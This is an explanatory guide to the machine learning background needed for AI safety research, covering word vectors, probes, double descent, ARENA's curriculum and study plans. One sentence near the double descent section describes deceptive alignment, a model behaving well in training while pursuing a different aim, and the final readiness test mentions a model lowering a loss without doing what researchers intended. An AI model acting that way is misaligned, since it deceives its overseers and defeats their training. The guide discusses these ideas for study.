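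Regularization methods, such as dropout and weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step), discourage memorization. A model in pretraining sees most of its text only about once, so developers often omit dropout. Someone who fine-tunes on 1,000 examples for several epochs faces the overfitting risk that the older courses describe, and should stop training when the held-out loss stops improving.

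Lessons on recurrent networks are still useful for learning how models predict the next word and why transformers replaced these networks. If the gradient is multiplied by 0.9 at each word, it is about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 words, so the network hardly learns from distant text. Attention connects each token directly to every earlier one. An hour on this problem is enough, and students can leave the different kinds of recurrent cell until they need them to understand a paper.

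Held-out testing has changed the most. In an older course, the student splits one dataset and knows that the model has never seen the test portion. A pretrained model's training data may include the benchmark. If the model has memorised 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 68%. Newly written questions avoid that problem, but they may not be independent. If a student tests for flattery with 200 prompts, made by filling ten names into each of 20 templates, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the student has only 20 independent observations. If half the responses are flattering, the standard error of that rate is about 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 independent prompts.

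Support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, were still in Stanford's 2022 vision syllabus but are easy to skip. So is the long sequence of convolutional designs in such courses, apart from ResNet, which made residual connections standard. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes convolution as a hard constraint that forces a network to treat every part of a picture alike. It argues for building in a preference instead, and cites a finding that image transformers, which have no such constraint, can handle shifted pictures more consistently after training than convolutional networks do.

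### Word vectors and directions

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a method for learning a vector for every word from unlabelled text, in 2013. In its skip-gram version, the program takes each word in turn and learns to predict the words around it. Every word has two vectors, $v$ for when it is the centre word and $u$ for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair, the program also draws $k$ random words and lowers the loss

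$$-\log \sigma(u_o \cdot v_c) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-u_i \cdot v_c),$$

where $c$ is the centre word, $o$ its real neighbour, $i$ runs over the random words and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the centre word's vector moves towards its neighbour's and away from the random ones.

Suppose "cat" has the centre vector (1, 0), its neighbour "purrs" has (0, 1) and the random word "tax" has (1, 0). The dot products of "cat" with the other two are 0 and 1, and the loss is 0.693 + 1.313, or about 2.01. The gradient for "cat" is (0.731, −0.5), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its vector to (0.927, 0.05) and lowers the loss to about 1.93. After billions of such steps, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

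Differences between word vectors also carry meaning. In the famous example, king − man + woman lands near queen. The usual test excludes the three input words as answers, which makes it easier to pass. With made-up vectors of (4, 1) for man, (4, 2) for woman, (6, 3) for king and (5, 5) for queen, the result is (6, 4). That is closer to king than to queen, so the test returns queen only because king is excluded. Real word vectors often behave this way, so the analogy shows a tendency in the vectors, not an exact rule.

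Word2vec users subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", and a steering vector applies the same subtraction to a transformer's activations on happy and sad prompts. Word2vec stores one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, whereas a transformer's residual stream at "bank" reflects the earlier words of the sentence. Adding a vector to the stream also changes what the remaining layers compute, which lets a researcher test whether the model uses that direction.

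Linear probes, like word2vec, put a dot product inside a logistic function. A probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ from an activation $h$, and the student trains $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples. If a probe can detect flattery, the layer that $h$ comes from contains information about flattery. The model may not use that information, so researchers often steer along $w$ to check whether the output changes.

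A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, describes an exercise on this, known as superposition, in which five rarely active features in two dimensions settle into a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the dot product of unit vectors at that angle is 0.31, so reading off one feature also picks up 31% of each neighbour. A happiness vector may shift other concepts too for the same reason.

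### The bias–variance curve and double descent

Most older courses include a U-shaped curve of test error against model size. It comes from a standard decomposition:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the gap between the true value and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. If the true value is 10 and a rigid model trained on three different training sets predicts 7, 8 and 9, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0.67. A flexible model that predicts 6, 10 and 14 has no bias but a variance of 10.67. Teachers inferred that as models grow, variance must eventually rise faster than squared bias falls, so that beyond some size a larger model does worse.

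In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested this on modern networks. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label. As the networks widened, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the network could only just fit its training set, then fell again. With no added label errors, the CIFAR-10 curve flattened out instead of peaking, but the peak still appeared on a harder image set and in translation transformers.

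Training longer had a similar effect. With wrong labels in the data, a large network's test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. More data sometimes made test error worse, because a larger training set moves the peak in test error towards larger models. Some medium-sized translation transformers did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that effectively only one network can fit the data at the peak, and matching every wrong label distorts it. Larger networks can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that also works on new examples. A blog version, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, illustrates this by fitting polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. The polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point matches the true curve very poorly, but one of degree 1,000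 passes through them all and stays close to the true curve.

The peak is easiest to calculate in linear regression. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ independent Gaussian features and label noise of variance 1, and the program chooses the smallest weights whenever several settings fit perfectly. Noise in the labels then adds $d/(n-d-1)$ to the test error when $d < n-1$, and $n/(d-n-1)$ when $d > n+1$. For 100 examples this gives:

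| Features | Error added by label noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

These figures leave out the bias. If all 1,000 features matter equally, the smallest-weight solution recovers only about a tenth of the signal, so a huge model isn't automatically good. It does well when the useful information lies along a few strong directions. A commenter on the blog post noticed that the polynomial example has this advantage built in. Its higher-degree terms are smaller, so the fit makes little use of them. When the commenter rescaled all the terms to the same size, the high-degree fit overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues tried the rescaling at degree 10,000 and got a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes.

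The bias-variance decomposition still holds, since it is algebra. Only the inference that variance must keep rising with model size was wrong. Wilson considers "trade-off" a misnomer and traces the second descent in test error back to at least 1989. In his example, a 15th-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher-degree terms did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every amount of data he tried.

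Double descent matters less for everyday language model work than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because normal training includes regularization and early stopping. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* also limits the claim to networks trained without either, though Nakkiran and colleagues still saw a peak in one series with weight decay and in another where they stopped each run at its best point. In pretraining, tokens usually far outnumber parameters, so both the classical curve and the double descent curve favour larger models.

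Fine-tuning 3 billion parameters on 1,000 examples is at the opposite extreme. By the old rule about parameter counts it should fail, yet it often works, so students should judge a run by its held-out loss instead. Safety researchers have another reason to study such cases, which is that when many networks fit the training data equally well, the data can't determine which one training produces. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a summary for alignment researchers, also discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different aim.

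### Circuits in image networks

Mechanistic interpretability also began with images. From 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series of articles on circuits, meaning groups of neurons whose connecting weights carry out a recognisable computation. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google built in 2014 to classify photographs. One of its neurons detects cars. The neuron's weights show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and that wheels in the upper part weaken its response.

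The researchers also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition later became the leading explanation for these neurons. At the end of 2021, Olah and a team at Anthropic published a similar analysis of small transformers, in which they identified induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, so once "Dursley" has appeared in the text, the model can complete it the next time "Durs" appears.

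The central method carried over to transformers. Researchers propose what a component does, check the proposal against the weights, and then remove the component to see what breaks. They can no longer rely on pictures as they did with image networks, where a researcher can look at the photographs that activate a neuron and read the layout from the weights. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens in a way that depends on the text. The first of the image articles is still a good introduction to the field for readers who already know convolutional networks, but others don't need to learn about vision just to read it.

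### What the older courses could not teach

In-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, became prominent with GPT-3 in 2020. Older courses treat training and testing as separate stages, but the examples in a prompt act like training data at test time. A researcher who puts two flattering answers in a test prompt as a format guide may be measuring the effect of those answers.

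Scaling laws also came after these courses were designed. In influential fits from 2020, a language model's loss fell by about 16% with each tenfold increase in parameters, given enough data, and did not start rising again in larger models. Post-training chatbots on human preferences became routine even later.

Some older courses generated text by sampling from a recurrent network, but they rarely treated sampling as part of measurement. An image classifier gives the same answer every time, whereas a chat model usually draws each token at random. The sampler divides the model's scores by the temperature before the softmax. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. Because the answers vary, one answer per prompt gives little information about rare behaviour.

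### ARENA's first week

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp in London, trains people specifically for safety work but still opens with classical material. ARENA's outline for its October–November 2026 programme begins with an optional week on PyTorch, convolutional and residual networks, optimization, backpropagation, hyperparameter search and two kinds of image generator. Transformers, steering vectors and linear probes come the following week. The course materials are free online.

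The first week teaches programming as much as vision. *From flat pixels to trainable feature hierarchies*, an independent guide, describes the exercises on convolutional networks, in which students assemble ResNet34, a 34-layer image classifier, from their own PyTorch modules and copy published weights into it. Karpathy's students check their GPT-2 the same way, and the backpropagation exercises resemble his micrograd. The image generators are the hardest part to justify for language model work.

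ARENA's curriculum is partly inherited. ARENA wrote in an early report that its second programme combined Jacob Hilton's curriculum with a bootcamp by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and began with five days of prerequisites. *How ARENA course material gets made* says that most exercises should come from active research, except those in the first chapter.

Most participants attend the first week, and ARENA reports that only two people skipped it in the May–June 2026 programme. On average, participants rated their own knowledge of neural networks at 5.7 out of 10 beforehand and 8.0 afterwards, and their PyTorch at 4.3 and 7.0. They gave the second ratings after the whole programme, so the gains include weeks of practice on transformers. They also estimated that learning the week's content on their own would have taken 2.6 weeks. These self-reports are decent evidence that people find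 the week useful, but ARENA has not compared it with a first week built entirely on language models. In the 2025 programme, three of the 28 participants named the fundamentals as their favourite part and eight named transformers and interpretability.

Kaieda, who studied the materials alone, suggests starting with the optimization exercises and then building a transformer. Most of Kaieda's difficulties came from losing track of tensor shapes, not from the mathematics, and building an image network is as good practice at tracking shapes as building a language model.

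### From vision to safety

One student had focused on convolutional networks at university and largely neglected language processing and reinforcement learning. The student discovered AI safety in June 2025, halfway through a master's thesis, then worked through ARENA's materials and published an account of the experience. The student already had most of the prerequisites, but still learned two things from the fundamentals chapter: how to use einops, a library for rearranging tensors, and where the familiar formula for cross-entropy comes from.

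Transformers took more work. The student had read a well-known illustrated guide before every machine learning exam, but it only fully made sense once they built the model. They reimplemented the original 2017 translation model from an empty repository and trained it for 32 hours on one GPU. Their model scored 27.45 on BLEU, compared with 27.30 in the original paper.

The GPT-2 that came next had a subtle bug in the normalization. The student's code did the equivalent of this:

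```python
x = self.ln1(x)
x = x + self.self_attention(x)
```

The first line overwrites the residual stream with its normalized version, whereas GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that goes into attention. The program still runs, but the results are worse. The finished model scored 29.8% on HellaSwag, compared with 31.5% for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 25% for random guessing.

Reinforcement learning was harder to learn from prepared notebooks, and the student understood the main algorithm only after rewriting it from scratch. Evaluation was more interesting than expected. The code mattered, but the student found it harder to judge whether an experiment measured what it was supposed to. A vision course gives little practice at this because image classification datasets come with labels.

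## How much general machine learning to learn first

The student who moved from computer vision to safety work had already studied machine learning at university. People who haven't must decide how much to learn before they attempt research, and advice ranges from a month of study to a doctorate.

### The case for a month or less

Nanda recommends that newcomers to interpretability spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before attempting anything longer. His reason is that some research skills take much longer to get feedback on than others. People find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, but they need weeks to judge how well they choose the next experiment and months to judge their research ideas. Most courses give little practice at these slower skills, so every extra course delays learning them. He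 also warns that nobody feels ready when the month ends.

Nanda and Smith believe that newcomers "wildly overestimate" the skills they need. In an online discussion, another researcher objected to a plan that newcomers often describe, which is to study linear algebra, probability, computational complexity, machine learning and deep reinforcement learning before starting on safety. The researcher recommended being "lazy in the CS sense", which means learning a topic such as singular value decomposition only when a project requires it, just as a lazy program calculates a value only when a later step needs it.

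Nanda assumes that readers already know basic Python and introductory machine learning. A complete beginner has to learn both first, and his month, or 200 hours, does not include that time. The general courses are most useful for this earlier stage.

### The case for a broader base

Mukobi's guide for research engineers has seven levels, each of which takes at least 100 to 200 hours. Software engineering, machine learning, deep learning and transformers come before reimplementing papers, and original experiments come last. Someone who took the levels in order would study for 600 to 1,200 hours before running an original experiment, or 14 to 28 months at ten hours a week. However, Mukobi doesn't insist on the order and expects many people to find engineering jobs before the last level.

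The best argument for this much study came from someone who hires engineers, in a reply to the guide. They were happy to hire people with good machine learning skills who were rusty on AI safety, because employees can learn the safety ideas on the job much more easily than the coding.

Mukobi later recommended much less, just one or two classes followed by many manageable projects with a mentor or talented collaborators. For people who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra, he outlined a 12-hour version, with five hours on the intuition behind machine learning, three on backpropagation and four on transformers.

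An alignment researcher who trained in theoretical computer science found it useful to spend three to six months learning machine learning alone, although it was something of a digression. The researcher also got a surprising amount out of final projects in graduate classes, which came with guidance on which problems matter and some mentoring from professors.

| Adviser | Study before independent research | Written for |
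|---|---|---|
| Nanda | At most 200 hours, after basic Python and introductory machine learning | Interpretability |
| Mukobi's later advice | One or two classes | Empirical safety research |
| The theoretical computer scientist | Three to six months | Alignment research in general |
| Mukobi's earlier guide | 600 to 1,200 hours, if taken in order | Research engineering |

Gleave argues that more people entering AI safety should do a doctorate. It gives students years to pursue a question that no company would fund, and practice at setting their own research agenda. Nanda, who has no PhD, replies that four to six years is a long time to spend away from a research job, and that a bad supervisor can make those years miserable.

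But doctoral students do research for most of their degree, so a PhD is more a slow, well-supervised start to research than a long preparation for it. Nanda thinks its main value is the chance to work under a better researcher, and he is happy for people to find that elsewhere.

### Theoretical work

Theorists have a stronger reason than experimenters to study widely. When nobody knows which mathematics will be useful, someone who has learned several fields is more likely to recognise the right tool. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, published a study guide that covers far more background than any of the general courses.

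One critic, writing after about a year of preparing for alignment work, accepts part of this but thinks the guide demands too much study before any contact with the problem. A theorist who wants an AI system to be conservative, in the sense of avoiding drastic actions, first has to decide what they mean by that, and then whether to formalise the idea or abandon it. Textbooks on probability, dynamical systems and economics give little practice at either decision. The critic would start with smaller problems that others have already isolated, since working on them narrows down the mathematics to learn.

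Some practical machine learning is useful to theorists too. MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, has a stream at the Alignment Research Center, a largely theoretical group. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, applicants to that stream need basic machine learning engineering experience, such as running experiments on small neural networks. Karpathy's first few videos would provide such practice.

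### Gaps that can wait

Learning things as they come up works only if students can fill the gaps quickly. Nanda thinks it is fine to pause a project for half a day to study something important. That is long enough to learn einops or the idea of a log-ratio, but not to become fluent in Python. Students who pause a project for three weeks will probably not return to it.

After the programme, ARENA asked its 2026 participants how long they would have needed to learn each week's content to the same standard on their own. Their answers give some idea of which subjects take longest.

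| Subject | Estimated time alone | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 weeks | 132 hours |
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 weeks | 104 hours |
| Transformers and interpretability | 2.4 weeks | 96 hours |
| Evaluations | 1.3 weeks | 52 hours |

These are guesses by people who had just been taught the material and enjoyed the teaching. Still, the order is plausible. Someone who wants to study how rewards shape a model should learn reinforcement learning before choosing a project, while someone building an evaluation can learn most of the engineering during the project.

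Experimental design is harder to pick up this way. Even after a week of teaching on evaluations, some participants told ARENA that they wanted clearer guidance on what makes a test strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Most of the general courses also neglect these subjects, so a student could finish both kinds of training without learning them properly.

### What programmes ask of applicants

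Programmes differ widely in how much machine learning they expect participants to know. MIT's *Week 0*, the optional preparation for MAIA's reading group, recommends six chapters of 3Blue1Brown's videos, which take about two hours. Afterwards, participants should be able to explain roughly how training works and describe the basic design of a transformer. The organisers expect that most people can skip even this, because the group aims for conceptual understanding.

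ARENA wants people who can code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. Those who get in receive about eight hours of preparation on PyTorch, einops and linear algebra before the optional week of fundamentals. These criteria don't require applicants to have finished a machine learning course. ARENA's other main criterion is how likely applicants are to work on safety instead of general AI development, which coursework can't demonstrate.

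Research fellowships ask for more evidence. LASR Labs gives participants 12 weeks to write and submit a safety paper, after an opening week spent choosing a project. The AIAF Fellowship, an eight-week paid programme with six places in 2026, sought people with a strong machine learning background who had thought hard about alignment, but it welcomed self-taught researchers. MATS, which provides a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, invites ambitious people from a wide range of backgrounds.

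The coding test is the most specific requirement in this list. A software engineer may already be able to pass it, while a mathematician who spends 200 hours watching deep learning lectures probably can't, though they may understand neural networks better.

### What happened to ARENA's participants

Published outcomes are weak evidence of how much preparation is enough. ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 programme, and 27 people (just under 5%) started. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had or were pursuing doctorates, and eight had come from safety work or another fellowship.

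Before the programme, ARENA's participants rated themselves at 3.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and 3.7 in both interpretability and evaluations. People can therefore be admitted with large gaps in their knowledge, though the ratings also depend on how modest people are. ARENA suggests that its many doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know.

| Career status on finishing | Participants |
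|---|---|
| Confirmed full-time safety job starting within four months | 6 |
| In a hiring process for a safety job | 6 |
| Applying for safety jobs | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 5 |
| Not planning to | 1 |

All six confirmed jobs came from offers that participants had before the programme began. Two of the six hiring processes came directly from attending. The survey took place on the last day, too early to count jobs found later, and there is no comparison with similar applicants who did not attend.

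BlueDot Impact reports a broader figure, that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained since 2022 now work on making AI go well. That is fewer than one in ten, and some of those people would surely be doing this work without the course. Neither organisation's numbers can show whether an applicant should have taken CS224n first.

One ARENA participant said the program's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than learning faster. Self-study plans often fail because they lack these, so a weekly call with another learner may help people studying alone more than a better textbook would.

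### Coding agents and the value of writing code

Mukobi expects machine learning engineering skills to matter less as AI systems get better at writing code. He knows someone without a computer science degree who joined MATS in 2023, had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments, and did very well. He still thinks knowing deep learning helps researchers decide which experiments to run. Agents have improved a lot since 2023, and the one that tuned Karpathy's training code is an example.

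More recent evidence suggests that agents also widen the range of things people attempt. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI allowed them to do. About 45% of the answers described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work the developer couldn't do before. But the survey also suggests that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. These are developers' own accounts, from a company that sells AI coding tools, so they are better evidence of what people feel able to do than of how well they do it.

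In Nanda's hiring experience, however, weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. He distinguishes quick experimentation from large-codebase engineering, which involves navigating a large codebase and writing code that others can maintain. He expects AI to take longer to automate large-codebase engineering, but most of the general courses teach quick experimentation. CS336 comes closest to teaching large-codebase engineering, but even its students work mostly on code they wrote themselves.

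Beginners also need enough skill to check an agent's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on whether people acquire that skill while AI helps them. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and all had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two tasks with Trio, a library for programs that handle several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Some had an AI assistant, and everyone took a quiz afterwards.

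The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers work. The difference was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unassisted score, not 17% as InfoQ (2026) reports.

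With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain. The reported effect size is 0.738 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 23 points. If each group had 26 people, the standard error of the difference is

$$23 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{26} + \frac{1}{26}} \approx 6.4,$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 30 points. The true loss could be slight or severe.

Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so stronger engineers may have been more likely to ask questions.

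The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives a likely reason for the gap. The group without AI made more errors specific to Trio and apparently learned from them. For example, a programmer who forgets `await` before a Trio function gets a warning that the function never ran, and learns how the library works by finding out why.

The experiment covered one library for less than half an hour, with a quiz immediately afterwards, so it didn't test what happens over a month of study. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Companies collect huge amounts of data on how people use AI, but those data mostly reflect skills people already have. Controlled trials can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The trials so far suggest that the effect on learning depends on how people divide the thinking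 between themselves and the AI.

Nanda's rules for students fit this evidence fairly well. In tutorials, students should use a chatbot only as a tutor and never paste in its code. In research, they should use AI coding tools heavily, but if a tool wrote most of the code for an important experiment, they should rewrite it by hand before publishing.

For the three sample tasks, this means writing one training loop, one attention head and one steering hook by hand, then letting an agent write the rest. Writing a second training loop from memory teaches much less than writing the first. Knowing how to check code has become more important, but general courses rarely teach it because their exercises come with tests.

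### 200 hours for a software engineer without mathematics

This plan is for someone who writes Python at work but last studied mathematics at school. The estimated hours add up to about 20 weeks at ten hours a week.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Linear algebra: 3Blue1Brown's series, then the Coursera course with all its exercises | 22 |
| Derivatives and the chain rule: Parr and Howard, up to the gradient of one neuron | 8 |
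| Probability and statistics: the relevant sections of *Dive into Deep Learning*, then Wahl's crash course | 25 |
| Karpathy's series without the WaveNet video, typing all the code | 35 |
| ARENA's exercises on transformers, TransformerLens and linear probes | 35 |
| The steering exercise | 15 |
| Units 1 to 3 of the Hugging Face smol course | 12 |
| The flattery experiment | 28 |
| Lambert's derivation of DPO, then the losses in two other papers | 10 |
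| Whatever turns out to be missing | 10 |

The mathematics takes 55 hours, more than a quarter of the total. Splitting each week evenly between the mathematics and Karpathy's series works better than finishing the mathematics first, because the first video needs only the chain rule and the second only basic probability. The engineer should finish the statistics before the flattery experiment.

Engineers can sensibly let an agent write the code for loading data and drawing charts, since they could write it themselves. But for attention, the loss and the steering hook, they are in roughly the position of the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial, who were experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar library.

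### 200 hours for a mathematician without programming practice

This plan is for someone with a mathematics degree who has written a few scripts but never a program of more than a page.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Python, the command line, Git and simple tests | 40 |
| Arrays in NumPy and PyTorch, including shapes and einops | 20 |
| Karpathy's micrograd, bigram, GPT and GPT-2 videos, typing and varying the code | 45 |
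| Ng's project course and the calculation of confidence intervals | 12 |
| The steering exercise, first with hooks and then with TransformerLens | 25 |
| Units 1 to 3 of the Hugging Face smol course | 12 |
| The flattery experiment | 32 |
| Lambert's derivation of DPO | 4 |
| Whatever turns out to be missing | 10 |

Forty hours of Python is very little, since Mukobi's guide allows 100 to 200 hours for software engineering alone. It is enough for this plan because the scripts for the sample tasks are short, but it won't prepare anyone for an engineering job at a large company. A mathematician aiming for ARENA should move some of the later hours to coding problems, since the coding test comes before anything about transformers.

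The mathematician should skip the linear algebra and calculus chapters in all general textbooks. Ng's course is worth the time even for someone who knows probability theory well, because a mathematics degree may include no experiments. For the first 60 hours, the mathematician should write code without AI help, except for using a chatbot to explain error messages.

ARENA also runs a Slack group for people studying its materials alone. Either learner could find a partner there, and an engineer and a mathematician would make a good pair.

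### When to stop

Hours are a poor measure of readiness, so both learners should take the same test, first after 100 hours and then every 25. It has three parts:

1. **Write the steering experiment from an empty file in one day.** Documentation is allowed but AI-written code isn't. The script must leave out the padding, try several layers and strengths, and compare the result with the unsteered model and a random vector.
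2. **Find hidden mistakes.** A friend or a coding agent takes ten short working scripts and plants one silent error in each, such as a missing gradient reset, dropout left on during testing, or a loss that includes the user's questions. The learner has half an hour per script and should find at least eight.
3. **Explain a new loss.** The learner picks a paper they haven't read, explains each term of its training loss, and names one way a model could lower the loss without doing what the researchers wanted.

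Ten scripts are better than five because a learner is less likely to pass a longer test by luck. Someone who finds such errors only half the time has a 19% chance of finding at least four out of five, but only about a 5% chance of finding at least eight out of ten.

The second part is the closest to what researchers now do with code written by agents, and it gives practice in debugging, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The planted errors should raise no warnings, because errors that do, like a missing `await`, are too easy to find.

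Anyone who passes all three parts should stop studying and start a project, even if half the plan is left. A learner who still fails one part after 200 hours should usually start too, on a project that depends less on the missing skill. For example, an engineer who can't explain a loss can still build an evaluation. A mathematician who can't write the steering script in a day needs more programming practice before doing experiments alone, but could already work with a partner who codes.
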